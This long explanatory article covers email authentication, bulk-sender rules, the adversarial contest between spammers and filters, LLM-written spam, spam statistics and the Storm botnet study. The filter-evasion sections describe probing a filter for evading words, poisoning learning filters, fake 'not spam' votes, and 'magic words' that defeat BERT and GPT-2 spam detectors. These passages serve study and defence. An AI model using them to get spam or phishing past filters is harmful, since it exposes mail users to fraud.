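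Spammers also stole people's passwords and took over their accounts. A spammer with a stolen account doesn't have to solve a CAPTCHA to open a new one, and can write to everyone in the address book under a name they recognise. Such spam is very difficult to catch with a filter that relies on the sender's past behaviour, because the account has years of normal use by its real owner.

### Three checks on one message

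Blocklists cover the machines that send mail, but readers see the "From" line, which a sender can forge. Three standards now let a receiving server check the domain in that line, which is the part of the address after the @ sign. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks whether a domain has authorised the sending machine. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) checks a digital signature that a domain has added to the message. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) checks whether a domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line.

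Suppose a bank owns `example.com` and sends a customer an alert from a server at 192.0.2.129. The return address in the MAIL FROM command is `bounce@mail.example.com`, and the "From" line shows `alerts@example.com`. The receiving server proceeds as follows.

1. **SPF.** The server takes the domain from the return address, `mail.example.com`, and looks up its SPF record in the DNS. The record is `v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.128/28 -all`. The middle part authorises the sixteen addresses from 192.0.2.128 to 192.0.2.143, and `-all` means that no others may send. The bank's server is in that range, so the message passes.
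2. **DKIM.** The message has a signature in its header that names `example.com` as the signing domain. The bank made it with a private key that it keeps secret. The server fetches the matching public key from the bank's part of the DNS and uses it to check the signature. In the words of Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, the domain's owner thereby claims "some responsibility" for the message.
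3. **DMARC.** The server compares the "From" domain with the domains that passed. The DKIM domain is identical to it. The SPF domain, `mail.example.com`, belongs to the same organisation, which is enough under the looser setting that nearly all domain owners use. One match would have been sufficient, so the message passes.
4. **Policy.** If neither domain had matched, the server would have consulted the bank's DMARC record, published at `_dmarc.example.com`. The record can request nothing (`p=none`), mark such mail as suspicious (`p=quarantine`) or treat the use of the name as invalid (`p=reject`).

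The comparison in step 3 is necessary because SPF and DKIM alone don't protect the "From" line. A spammer who owns `example.net` can publish an SPF record for it, sign messages with its key, and still write the bank's address in the "From" line. Both checks pass, but for `example.net` instead of the bank's domain. The spammer could also register `examp1e.com`, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and set up all three standards there.

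| | Bank's alert | Forged "From" line | Lookalike domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain in the "From" line | `example.com` | `example.com` | `examp1e.com` |
| SPF | Pass for `mail.example.com` | Pass for `example.net` | Pass for `examp1e.com` |
| DKIM | Pass for `example.com` | Pass for `example.net` | Pass for `examp1e.com` |
| Does either match the "From" line? | Yes, both | No | Yes, both |
| DMARC | Pass | Fail | Pass |

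### What a pass proves

The lookalike domain passes because its owner did authorise the message. Herr and Levine (2026) state in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* that a pass is not a judgement about the message or the domain's owner, and doesn't guarantee that the mail is safe or wanted. DMARC also ignores the display name, the free text that many mail programs show in place of the address, so a spammer can put the bank's name there and use an unrelated domain. Because the checks apply to domains, they can't tell one user of a webmail service from another, and a message from a hijacked account passes them all.

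Authentication is still useful because it lets a filter keep a reliable record of the mail each domain sends. The filter can base a domain's reputation only on mail that passes authentication. Otherwise, a forger could damage a bank's reputation by sending spam in its name, or use the bank's good reputation to get spam delivered. Kitterman expects domain reputations to be more accurate than those of IP addresses, since organisations tend to keep their domains for longer.

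Legitimate mail can fail these checks too. A customer might have given the bank an alumni address that forwards to a private mailbox. The forwarded message arrives from the university's server, which isn't in the bank's SPF record, so SPF will probably fail. The DKIM signature usually survives forwarding, but a mailing list that adds a footer can break it. For this reason Herr and Levine tell receivers not to reject mail solely because the domain's policy is `p=reject`. They advise domain owners to start with `p=none` and study receivers' reports, which can take many months, before asking for a stricter policy. Domain owners can also be careless and allow too much, for example by ending an SPF record in `+all`, which authorises every machine on the internet to send mail for the domain.

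Sender authentication developed slowly. Paul Vixie, who had helped start the first blocklist, proposed a DNS check on return addresses in 2002. DMARC first appeared in 2015 as an informational document. It became a formal standard only in 2026, as SIDN's *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security* reports, more than forty years after Postel's rules for sending mail. By then the largest mailbox providers already required it of bulk senders.

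### The rules for bulk senders

A domain owner who publishes no authentication records makes forgery easier but bears only part of the harm. Google gave owners a stronger reason to publish them by making authentication a condition of reaching Gmail users. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, writes that many bulk senders had set up their systems so badly that attackers could easily hide among them. After Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail in 2022, the number of unauthenticated messages users received fell by 75%. Google then announced stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024, and Yahoo adopted similar ones.

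Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts mail from all of a domain's subdomains together, and a domain that reaches the limit once is a bulk sender permanently. A bulk sender must use SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC record. At least one of the domains checked by SPF and DKIM must match the domain in the "From" line. The DMARC policy can be `p=none`, which asks for no action against forgeries.

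Two further rules concern whether people want the mail. Marketing messages must let recipients unsubscribe with one click, and the sender should act on the request within 48 hours. Senders should also keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.1% (about five reports per 5,000 messages) and never let it reach 0.3% (about fifteen). Each spam report therefore counts against the sender's domain as well as training the filter.

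Google introduced the penalties gradually. HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection* reports that Google at first returned temporary errors for a small portion of the mail that broke the rules, so that senders could find and fix the problem. Since November 2025 it has enforced the rules more strictly, including by permanently rejecting mail. Mail without proper authentication may be refused or go to the junk folder. Too many spam reports make a sender's mail less likely to reach the inbox, and the sender can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its spam-report rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row.

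Microsoft's consumer mail services, including Outlook.com, followed in 2025 with rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day. Puneeth (2025) announced the rules on 2 April in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, and Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* gives 5 May as the date they took effect. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains that SPF and DKIM must both pass and at least one must match the "From" line. Otherwise, the server refuses the message with that error code.

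The published effects are large but mostly concern authentication. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports figures Google released in October 2024. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, 265 billion fewer in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practices. If the percentage and the total describe the same period, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages remained. Valimail, which sells authentication services, also counted 2.5 million domains that newly adopted authentication or DMARC in the first sixty days of 2024.

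These numbers are stronger evidence about incentives than about how much less spam people received. Standards that had been available for years spread quickly once a few companies with a very large share of the world's mailboxes required them. The drop in spam is harder to judge, because some of the missing messages were forgeries but others were surely legitimate mail whose senders have since fixed their settings, and a spammer with its own domain can comply with every technical rule.

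### New wording is cheaper than a new identity

A language model makes it easy for a spammer to reword an email for every recipient, which defeats fingerprints of known spam and makes word counts less reliable. But rewording doesn't change the machine, domain or account that sends the email. If fifty recipients report differently worded emails from one domain, all fifty reports still count against that domain, and the filter can use them to stop the next email from it, whatever the wording.

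To escape that record, the spammer has to infect another computer, register another domain, or open or steal another account. This usually takes more time and money than writing a new paragraph. A new identity also has no good history. Google advises senders to increase their volume gradually, and it enforces its rules sooner against domains that have only recently begun to send in bulk. A spammer who wanted to send Gmail users a million messages a day while keeping each domain below 5,000 would need more than 200 domains, and recipients' reports would ruin the domains' reputations one by one. Honest newcomers also have to build up a record, which is a drawback of judging mail this way.

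The method is much weaker against someone who doesn't need to send many messages. A fraudster who sends twenty carefully written emails a day from an ordinary webmail account passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks, shares a server with millions of honest users, and may never be reported often enough to stand out.

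## How did spammers adapt, and which side adapted faster?

Spammers changed whatever the filter was measuring, as long as the message could still sell something. They altered words when filters counted words, and some opened accounts and voted on what counted as spam when filters learned from users' reports. The best long-run data suggest that spammers dropped many tactics within about a year of a new filter release, while hand-written rules took two or three years to catch up with new kinds of spam. But a lot of spam hardly changed, and other defences adapted much faster than the rules.

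### Misspellings, random text and pictures

A filter that counts words has no data on a word it hasn't seen before, so it can't at first use "vi@gra" as evidence of spam. Rule writers responded by listing the variants. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, quote a SpamAssassin rule that looks for "Vagira", "Vigara", "Viaggra" and "Viaegra", which a spammer could evade with a fifth spelling. Graham found that learning filters soon picked up such spellings on their own.

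Random text helped spammers mainly against collaborative filters, because copies of a message with different nonsense no longer matched the fingerprints of reported spam. Botnet software could vary every copy automatically.

Spammers could also put the sales pitch in a picture, which left a text filter with no words to count. Filters then needed software that recognises letters in images, and spammers added visual noise to confuse it. Wang, Irani and Pu (2014), in *Is Email Business Dying?*, found image attachments in less than 5% of the messages throughout a large spam archive covering 1998 to 2013. They suggest one reason may be that services such as Gmail hid images until the reader chose to display them. That would have weakened the trick without filters having to read the pictures.

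### Padding spam with innocent words

Spammers began to add innocent words to their messages because these words lower a message's spam probability. In Graham's formula, a word with a spam probability of 0.01 exactly cancels one at 0.99. If five words at 0.99 are the only ones that affect the result, the message's spam probability is almost 1. If the spammer adds five words at 0.01, it drops to 0.5 and the message reaches the inbox.

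The hard part for spammers is knowing which words the filter counts as evidence of legitimate mail. To measure how hard this is, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, used 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users to build two filters, one naive Bayesian and one based on logistic regression. They then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the currently blocked spam past each filter.

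| Source of the added words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random words from a dictionary | Makes it worse | Makes it worse |
| The most common words in ordinary English | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| Words found by testing messages on the filter | 30 | 30 |

The ranges reflect different samples of English, such as news stories and Usenet posts. Adding random words backfired because so many spammers had already tried it that an unusual word was more likely to appear in spam than in a friend's email.

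The last row of the table requires an attacker who can see the filter's verdicts. That is not very hard at a webmail service, since anybody can open an account and send mail to it. The attacker starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks, and changes one word at a time until the verdict changes. This gives a message that only just counts as spam. The attacker then adds each word in the dictionary to that message in turn, and lists the words that get it accepted.

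Lowd and Meek set their filters to flag 10% of wanted mail as spam, partly because the users' labels contained errors. No provider would accept that rate, but the filters were easier to beat at 5%, a more realistic setting.

All users shared one filter because each had labelled too few messages to train their own. Pooling reports lets people learn from each other's spam, but it also makes the attack more valuable, because a word list that works on the shared filter works for every mailbox behind it. With a personal filter like Graham's, the spammer would have to guess that "Lisp" was the word to use, and the guess would be useless for the next recipient.

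The best remedy Lowd and Meek found, in preliminary results, was to retrain the filter often and give extra weight to the latest messages. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) reports a similar weakness in newer spam detectors built on the early language models BERT and GPT-2. The detectors failed to flag any spam when certain "magic words" came at the very beginning of an email, and the effect gradually declined as the words moved further down.

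### Corrupting what the filter learns

Padding can also damage the filter. When people report a padded message, the filter learns to treat the message's innocent words as signs of spam, and it may start to block wanted mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), a review of such experiments in a security magazine, describes a case in which this raised the false positive rate.

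An attacker can deliberately mistrain a filter that learns from incoming mail. In 2008 tests on SpamBayes, an open-source Bayesian filter, an attacker who controlled just 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable. The attacker sends spam containing a large part of the dictionary, and the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. It then filters out so much wanted mail that the user may well switch it off.

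A narrower version of the attack targets one message that the attacker expects somebody else to send, such as a rival's bid for a contract. If the attacker can guess much of its wording, they can send spam containing the same words, which trains the filter to block it. In the tests, this kept the message out of the inbox 90% of the time. Checking how each new training message affects the filter's accuracy, and leaving out those that lower it, greatly reduced the damage from the dictionary version.

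Spammers could use false "not spam" votes to get their mail into the inbox. Webmail users can mark a wanted message in the junk folder "not spam", and the provider trains its filter on these votes. A spammer who controls accounts at the provider can send them the same spam as everybody else, then use a program to mark it "not spam". These votes counteract honest users' spam reports, so the address that sent the mail can keep sending for longer.

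This happened on a large scale. At Yahoo, 63% of "not spam" votes came from users who never reported any spam. Some honest people surely use only the "not spam" button, but it is hard to believe that they cast most of those votes. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues analysed four months of votes at a large webmail provider and looked for groups of accounts that voted alike. They identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

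The "compromised" accounts had presumably belonged to real people, but other spammers opened new ones. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that Microsoft had sued Boris Mizhen, a Connecticut spammer, over mail that phony webmail accounts had marked as "not spam". Mizhen had paid Microsoft $2 million in an earlier settlement. One of his associates insisted that the messages weren't spam, because so many users had moved them out of the junk folder.

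### A game in which every disguise has a price

By 2004 researchers had begun to treat the contest between spammers and filters as a game. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that ordinary learning methods assume the data don't react to the filter. Some methods allow for data that change over time, but not for spam that changes because of the filter.

In their game, a classifier tries to label messages correctly and an adversary alters the bad ones to get them through. Call the original message x, and call the cheapest altered version that the filter would accept x′. W(x, x′) is the total cost of the alterations, and ΔU is what the spammer gains by getting the message accepted. The spammer alters the message only if

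W(x, x′) < ΔU

The cost includes lost sales, because a spammer gains nothing from a message so well disguised that nobody buys.

The fake Western Union message from Cormack's survey is a useful example, although Dalvi and colleagues worked with a naive Bayesian filter. The message scored 10.2 points against a threshold of 5.0. Adding a real name and a "To" line would cost nothing but remove only 1.1 points. Moving the site to a new domain not yet on any blocklist would remove 7.1 points, enough to get the message through. The spammer would do this if the mailing was likely to earn more than the price of a domain.

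The filter's designer can make the same calculation to work out which disguises are worth using, then build a filter that flags messages altered in those ways as likely spam. In experiments on spam, this often did far better than an ordinary filter. The spammer can then adjust to the new filter, and so on.

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows exactly how the filter works, though they admitted this was unlikely in practice. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic and instead studied how an attacker could learn enough by probing it. Even without perfect knowledge, a defender only needs a filter that costs more to beat than the spammer can earn, not one that nobody can beat.

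### Six filters and twelve years of spam

None of this shows how quickly real spammers adapted. Guerra and colleagues measured that by running six releases of SpamAssassin, from 2002 to 2009, on the same 2,223,353 spam messages from 1998 to 2010. Each release contains what its developers knew about spam at the time, so running it on older and newer mail shows how well that knowledge lasted.

The messages came from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter has collected since 1998 with spam traps, addresses set up only to attract spam. Guerra and colleagues used only the rules that examine the message itself. They switched off blocklist lookups because the old lists no longer existed. For each message, they counted the matching rules in each release and called the release with the most matches the best detector. Ranking the releases by total score gave similar results.

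Each release except the oldest, which had no predecessor to compete with, did best on spam from the year before it came out. The January 2007 release is the clearest case. It was the best detector for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. The developers had written rules for the spam they had seen, and much of that spam had disappeared within a year.

A release can still catch spam after a later release becomes the best detector by matching that spam with more rules. These figures therefore don't show what share of spam each release flagged. Guerra and colleagues sorted the messages into four groups by how the six releases treated them, and the overall shares below are calculated from the figures for those groups.

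| SpamAssassin release | Rules | Share of the whole archive flagged |
|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | 655 | 30% |
| July 2003 | 591 | 39% |
| June 2004 | 463 | 35% |
| June 2005 | 500 | 44% |
| January 2007 | 636 | 80% |
| June 2009 | 475 | 87% |

The complete filter would have caught more, since the threshold of 5.0 was set for scores that include points from blocklists. Still, the differences are large. The 2007 release flagged nearly all the messages in the two biggest groups, which together made up 77% of the archive.

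Guerra and colleagues call one of these groups, 41% of all messages, "classical" spam. They think it was mostly mail that openly used words like "Viagra". The 2002 release flagged 57% of it, and later releases flagged more. Classical spam still made up about 20% of spam at the end of the period.

The other big group, 36% of the archive, is better evidence of speed. It became the most common kind of spam around 2004, when the filter releases of the time flagged less than a tenth of it. The 2005 release flagged 22%. No release flagged practically all of it until January 2007, so for nearly three years the content rules missed most spam of the most common kind. A smaller group, 12% of the archive, began to grow in 2007, and no release could detect it until June 2009.

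The last group, 11% of the messages, mostly dates from before 2002. The newest release flagged almost none of it, although the 2007 release had flagged a third. Developers drop rules that no longer seem useful, so a filter can stop recognising old tricks. Guerra and colleagues also found signs that by 2010 some spammers were returning to tactics from 2006, which the newest rules no longer covered well. They suggested running old and new filters together.

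### Tactics that died out and tactics that persisted

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Calton Pu and Steve Webb tracked individual spam tactics over time. Some tactics died out, while others persisted even though filters detected them. Pu and Webb suggested, for example, that spammers stopped using formatting code to hide words because filters had started detecting it.

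Guerra and colleagues agree, because SpamAssassin introduced rules against such tricks in 2004 and spammers used them less. But Pu and Webb date the start of the decline to the end of 2003, some months before those rules came out. Other filters may have caused it, or spammers may have had their own reasons for dropping the tricks.

The use of many tactics changed greatly after filters added a rule to detect them. Forged message identifiers that poorly imitated Microsoft Outlook fell from 23% of spam to 1%, and subject lines all in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. Other tactics became more common after filters began to detect them, such as illegal characters in subject lines, which rose from 1% to 5%.

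Guerra and colleagues list ten examples of tactics that persisted, and five of them concern the name that a sending computer gives in the HELO command at the start of a connection. Spammers can correct a badly forged identifier or stop using capitals with a small change to their software. A strange HELO name, though, often comes from an infected home computer, and spammers plausibly found it much harder to make thousands of those look like proper mail servers. This would fit the general pattern that wording is easier to change than the means of sending.

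In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study with 169,274 messages collected up to 2007, mostly from one mail server and a group of South African schools.

| Trend over the study period | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Died out | 48% of tactics | 51% of tactics |
| Persisted | 13% | 31% |
| Fluctuated or mixed | 39% | 18% |

The two studies found that similar shares of spam tactics died out, but the similarity may be partly luck. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact definitions, so Irwin and Friedman had to write their own. The studies also used different versions of SpamAssassin, with only about half the tests in common. And Irwin and Friedman counted tactics as extinct even if they were consistently absent from their mail, though these may never have been common enough to die out.

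An earlier analysis concluded that rapid change in spam was a myth. According to Guerra and colleagues, Terry Sullivan summarised how SpamAssassin's rules responded to 2,500 messages and found that 70% of the information lay in a pattern that stayed the same over time, and only 16% in one that changed. The sample was small and predated the big shift of 2004, but his finding is compatible with the later results, because a spammer can change a few features that matter to the filter and leave the rest of the message alone.

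### What spam traps miss

Some of the drop from 65% to 30% may come from Guenter's archive losing one of its spam traps instead of from spammers changing tactics. Wang and colleagues report that the trap had a wildcard address, which accepts mail for any name at its domain. It received more and more spam in 2006, mostly duplicates, and Guenter later disabled it. The other releases also declined after they came out, so the general pattern doesn't depend on that one year.

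Traps also have a broader bias toward senders who mail any address they can find, and they miss those who choose their victims. Because traps receive no wanted mail, they can't be used to measure false positives, and a filter could score 100% on the archive by blocking everything.

We also can't tell from the archive how much spam reached inboxes. A blocklist might have stopped many of these messages before SpamAssassin examined their text, and a Bayesian filter trained on the previous week's reports might have caught others that the rules missed. Finally, the timing doesn't prove that the rules caused spammers to change. Wang and colleagues found that the most common topic in the archive also kept changing, from business news to software and various other products, and some tactics may have disappeared along with the products they advertised.

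### Which side was faster?

Spammers adapted faster than the developers who wrote filter rules by hand. The gap between the releases Guerra and colleagues tested grew from nine months to more than two years. Spammers could test their messages on a new release from the day it came out, but developers had to wait to respond to a new kind of spam until it was common enough to be worth their time. Guerra and colleagues estimate that it had to reach about 10% of the total.

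Other parts of the defence adapted much faster. Learning filters could update after every report, and blocklists within hours. So a new trick might get past the rules for two years but past a well-trained filter for only days or weeks. This probably explains why spam filters remained useful even though their rules were so far behind.

Many spammers adapted more slowly than they could have. In 2010, only about 60% of spam best matched the newest filter release. More than 15% best matched the 2007 release, and the rest matched even older ones. The kind of spam that the 2007 release could detect almost perfectly still made up nearly half of the archive's mail three years later. Guerra and colleagues suggest that its senders were using old bulk-mail software or still believed that the old methods worked. Those methods may have still worked on some recipients, since not everyone had an up-to-date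 filter.

A few senders invented new tricks, and many others copied them late or not at all. Filters designed for old tricks could stop the laggards, so developers were free to work on the newer ones. It is therefore a little misleading to treat spammers as a single opponent who always makes the best move.

### Spam written by language models

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They estimate that by the end of that period, AI was writing at least 51% of the spam and 14% of business email compromise, a kind of fraud that typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

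Nobody can tell for certain whether a particular email came from a language model, so the study used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a dividing line. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before then, so the study could count any that a detector attributed to AI as false positives and choose settings that produced few of them. It also tested the detectors on emails generated for the purpose. All three detectors found a steady rise in AI-generated emails after ChatGPT's release, and the study's estimates come from the most precise one.

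These estimates are conservative because a detector that rarely mistakes human writing for AI text will miss some AI text. They could be too high if human-written spam became more polished after 2022, for instance through better translation software, because the detector would then wrongly flag more of it than it did in the old emails. But this probably explains at most a small part of the rise from almost nothing to half of all spam, because the rise is so large.

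The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, but they didn't convey more urgency than the others, and the sales methods had changed little. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) also shows spam messages that appear to be reworded versions of each other, and compares this to how marketers test alternative wordings.

Hao and colleagues' data can't show whether more of this spam got through, because they consist of emails that Barracuda had detected. Any AI-written spam that evaded the company's filters would be missing from the sample. The title of Barracuda's article refers to spam in "your inbox", but the text describes the average junk folder. Hao told TechRepublic, for its article *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that attackers mainly use AI to evade filters and remove errors. Evasion may well be their aim, but the study didn't measure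 whether they succeed.

Laboratory tests show that rewording spam can work very well against some filters. SpamAssassin let through up to 73.7% of spam messages rewritten by a language model, compared with at most 0.4% when a program replaced words using a dictionary. Each rewritten email cost 0.17 cents. A million unique emails would therefore cost $1,700, but a spammer could instead buy a thousand versions for $1.70 and send each to a thousand people.

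The results for commercial filters are harder to interpret. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* tested 63 fraudulent emails written with GPT-4o on three webmail services. According to Teesside University's figures, Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%, while Yahoo blocked 90%. But Yahoo also wrongly flagged about 60% of the legitimate AI-written emails, so it evidently wasn't very good at telling the two apart. A test with 63 emails also leaves out much of what large providers rely on, such as a sender's record and reports from thousands of recipients.

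On this evidence, AI-written text gets past filters that depend on wording, but nobody has shown that it has made spam as a whole more successful. In targeted fraud, personal details may matter more than polished writing. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) found in a field experiment with 7,700 people that personalised AI-written emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, regardless of who wrote the generic ones.

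AI was writing half of the spam in Barracuda's data about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, although the tool was public and cheap from the start. SpamAssassin's developers had needed about as long to catch up with the new spam of 2004. The share of AI-written spam has presumably risen since April 2025, because the models have become cheaper and better.

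## How much spam is sent, and how much reaches the inbox?

Spam fell from about 88% of email in 2010 to 45% in 2025, according to figures from two different security companies. Estimates of how much spam reaches an inbox range from less than one message in 10,000 to more than one in 100. The most detailed evidence comes from researchers who got inside a spammer's network in 2008 and followed nearly half a billion messages from the computers that sent them to the websites they advertised.

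### Spam's share of email since 2003

Nobody can count all the world's email, so each figure describes the mail that a company or group of companies handled. The oldest figures below come from Caslon Analytics' online reference guide *Spam Regulation*, Pew Research Center (2003) and a 2004 U.S. Senate hearing. The newest comes from the security company Kaspersky (2026). MAAWG, the Messaging Anti-Abuse Working Group, is an alliance of internet providers and telecom companies.

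| Period | Spam's share | Mail covered |
|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | 55% | Messages scanned by MessageLabs, a filter company |
| 2003 | Up to 80% | Mail arriving at AOL |
| 2004 | 64% to 83% | All email, by the range of estimates a committee chairman gave |
| March 2006 | 80% | A MAAWG sample of 100 million mailboxes |
| 2010 | About 88% | Mail monitored by Symantec, a security company |
| 2025 | 44.99% | Mail monitored by Kaspersky |

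Motherboard's *Spam Is Dead, Long Live Spam* gives MAAWG's figure for a year around 2010 as 88% to 90%, close to Symantec's.

Absolute volumes are harder to find. In 2003 AOL and MSN each reported blocking 2.4 billion spam messages a day, which for AOL came to about 67 per inbox. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) cites an estimate of more than 120 billion a day worldwide. In 2012 the usual figure was 90 to 100 billion. Part of the drop may be due to the seizure in March 2011 of Rustock, a botnet that could send 30 billion messages a day. Kaspersky's announcement for 2025 gives a percentage but no total.

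### Why the figures don't form one series

The 88% and 45% figures aren't directly comparable because the companies were measuring different things. In 2003, MessageLabs' and AOL's figures differed by 25 percentage points, and both may have been right about their own customers. For example, people who had used the same AOL address for years may have received more spam than the average office worker.

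The share of spam a company reports also depends on where along the route it counts. Suppose senders try to deliver 1,000 messages to a server, and 880 of them are spam. A company that counts every attempt will report 88% spam. Now suppose the server uses blocklists to refuse 800 of the spam messages before receiving their text, which is roughly the proportion of incoming mail that Yahoo refused in 2011. The content filter then receives 80 spam messages and 120 others, so a company that counts there will report 40%. The same mail on the same day can therefore produce figures as far apart as Symantec's and Kaspersky's. Kaspersky says its figure comes from its "telemetry", the data its products send back, but doesn't say where along the route it counts.

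The definitions differ too. MAAWG counts "abusive email". Kaspersky includes scams, malware and phishing (posing as somebody else to get passwords or money), some of which isn't bulk mail. A company also can't count spam it fails to recognise. Kaspersky describes spammers who abused the team-invitation feature of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, so that their text arrived from genuine OpenAI addresses. A filter that mistakes such a message for a real invitation counts it as legitimate mail.

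Some figures changed meaning as people repeated them. Caslon Analytics notes that journalists reported MAAWG's figure, 80% of the mail in a sample of mailboxes, as 80% of "Internet traffic". Other figures can't be converted into a number of messages. The filter company Brightmail counted more than 7.5 million spam "attacks" in June 2003, but one attack could be anything from 100 messages to several million.

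Even consistent percentages wouldn't show whether the volume of spam was falling, because spam's share also depends on how much other mail people receive. If a mailbox gets 88 spam messages and 12 others in one month, and 100 spam messages and 122 others in a month years later, spam's share has fallen from 88% to 45% although its volume has risen. In this example, other mail grows about tenfold. That is a lot, but shops, banks and social networks now send many automatic messages that hardly existed when people wrote most email by hand.

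Spam probably did decline around 2012. Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) quotes that year's report from Kaspersky, which called the fall in volume "unprecedented" and attributed it mainly to better protection. Nearly every mail service by then had a filter, and these typically caught at least 98% of spam. Kaspersky sells filters, so it had a reason to favour this explanation, but it also said that advertisers were moving to social networks and coupon services. It found shops advertising on Facebook from IP addresses it had previously seen in spam, so some of the same sales pitches were reaching people elsewhere. Less spam also does not necessarily mean less danger. Kaspersky's products detected over 144 million malicious or unwanted attachments in 2025, 15% more than the year before.

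### Inside the Storm botnet

Spammers know how many messages they send and how many sales result, but they have no reason to publish either number. Before 2008 the best-known figure came from the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported that Howard Carmack, the "Buffalo Spammer", had made one sale for about every 2,800 messages advertising a herbal stimulant. Kanich and colleagues wanted a proper measurement and concluded that "the best way to measure spam is to be a spammer", though they managed to do this without sending any spam of their own.

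The researchers used the Storm botnet, whose infected computers had two roles. Workers sent the spam, and proxies relayed orders to the workers from a few master servers, which the operators probably ran themselves. A newly infected computer became a proxy if other machines on the internet could connect to it, and a worker otherwise. The researchers could therefore place their own proxies between the master servers and the workers by deliberately infecting computers that accepted these connections. They ran eight proxies this way, isolated inside virtual machines.

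When a worker requested a job, the master server sent a message template, a list of email addresses, and lists of phrases and links to insert into the template. As the job passed through one of the eight proxies, the researchers' software replaced the spammers' links with links to the researchers' own websites. The worker then composed a slightly different message for each address, tried to deliver them all, and reported which deliveries had succeeded.

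The team also added the addresses of their own test accounts to each list, so they could later check where the messages ended up. They deleted the successful deliveries to those accounts from the workers' reports to keep the botnet's operators from noticing.

One of the websites was a near-exact copy of the online pharmacy that Storm advertised, which mainly sold drugs such as Viagra. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but anyone who clicked "Checkout" got an error page. Kanich and colleagues counted that click as a sale, though they couldn't tell whether the visitor would have completed the purchase or had a valid card. Another website copied Storm's method of recruiting computers. It offered a program that people supposedly needed to view a postcard from a friend. Storm's version infected the computer, but the researchers' version only notified them that somebody had run it.

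The ethical argument was that this could only reduce harm. The same people would have received the spam anyway, because workers switch to another proxy whenever one disappears, and those who clicked now landed on a harmless page.

Most of the traffic to the pharmacy site came from software, so counting every request as an interested reader would have greatly overstated interest in the spam. Security companies automatically follow links in spam, and computers that the team identified as these crawlers made 87% of all requests other than those for images. The team could spot many of them because each pharmacy link had its own identifier, and a single computer that opened several people's links was probably not a customer.

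### From 347 million messages to 28 attempted purchases

The pharmacy campaign ran from 21 March to 15 April 2008. Two shorter campaigns used the postcard trick, one of them timed for April Fools' Day.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned to workers | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million (23.8%) | 21.1 million (25.2%) | 10.1 million (25.2%) |
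| Reached an inbox | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Tried to buy, or ran the program | 28 | 316 | 225 |

The top row counts messages, which outnumbered the people they were sent to. Only 61.5% of the addresses on the pharmacy lists were unique, so the average address was sent the advertisement 1.6 times.

Mail servers turned away about three-quarters of the messages. Kanich and colleagues mention both blocklists and addresses that didn't exist, but their study can't separate the two causes. Blocklists surely caused much of this (one that the researchers monitored held between four and six million addresses at any time), but two economists quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) went too far in crediting them with all of it.

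About one in 33,000 pharmacy messages sent led to a visit, and one visitor in 376 tried to buy something. That is one attempted purchase per 12.4 million messages sent, or one per 3 million that a server accepted. Conversable Economist gives 3 million as the number sent, which makes the spam look four times as effective as it was. By either count, the conversion rate was many hundreds to thousands of times lower than the rate Carmack reportedly achieved with his herbal stimulant, although that was a different product, sold years earlier.

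The fake postcards did much better than the pharmacy. About one visitor in twelve ran the program. It was free and seemed to come with a message from a friend, so people had less reason to hesitate than when a stranger asked for their credit card.

Most people who clicked did so within a day, but only about 10% clicked right away, and another 10% took between a week and a month. A filter that identifies spam a few minutes late may therefore still be useful, if the mail service can remove messages from the inbox after delivering them.

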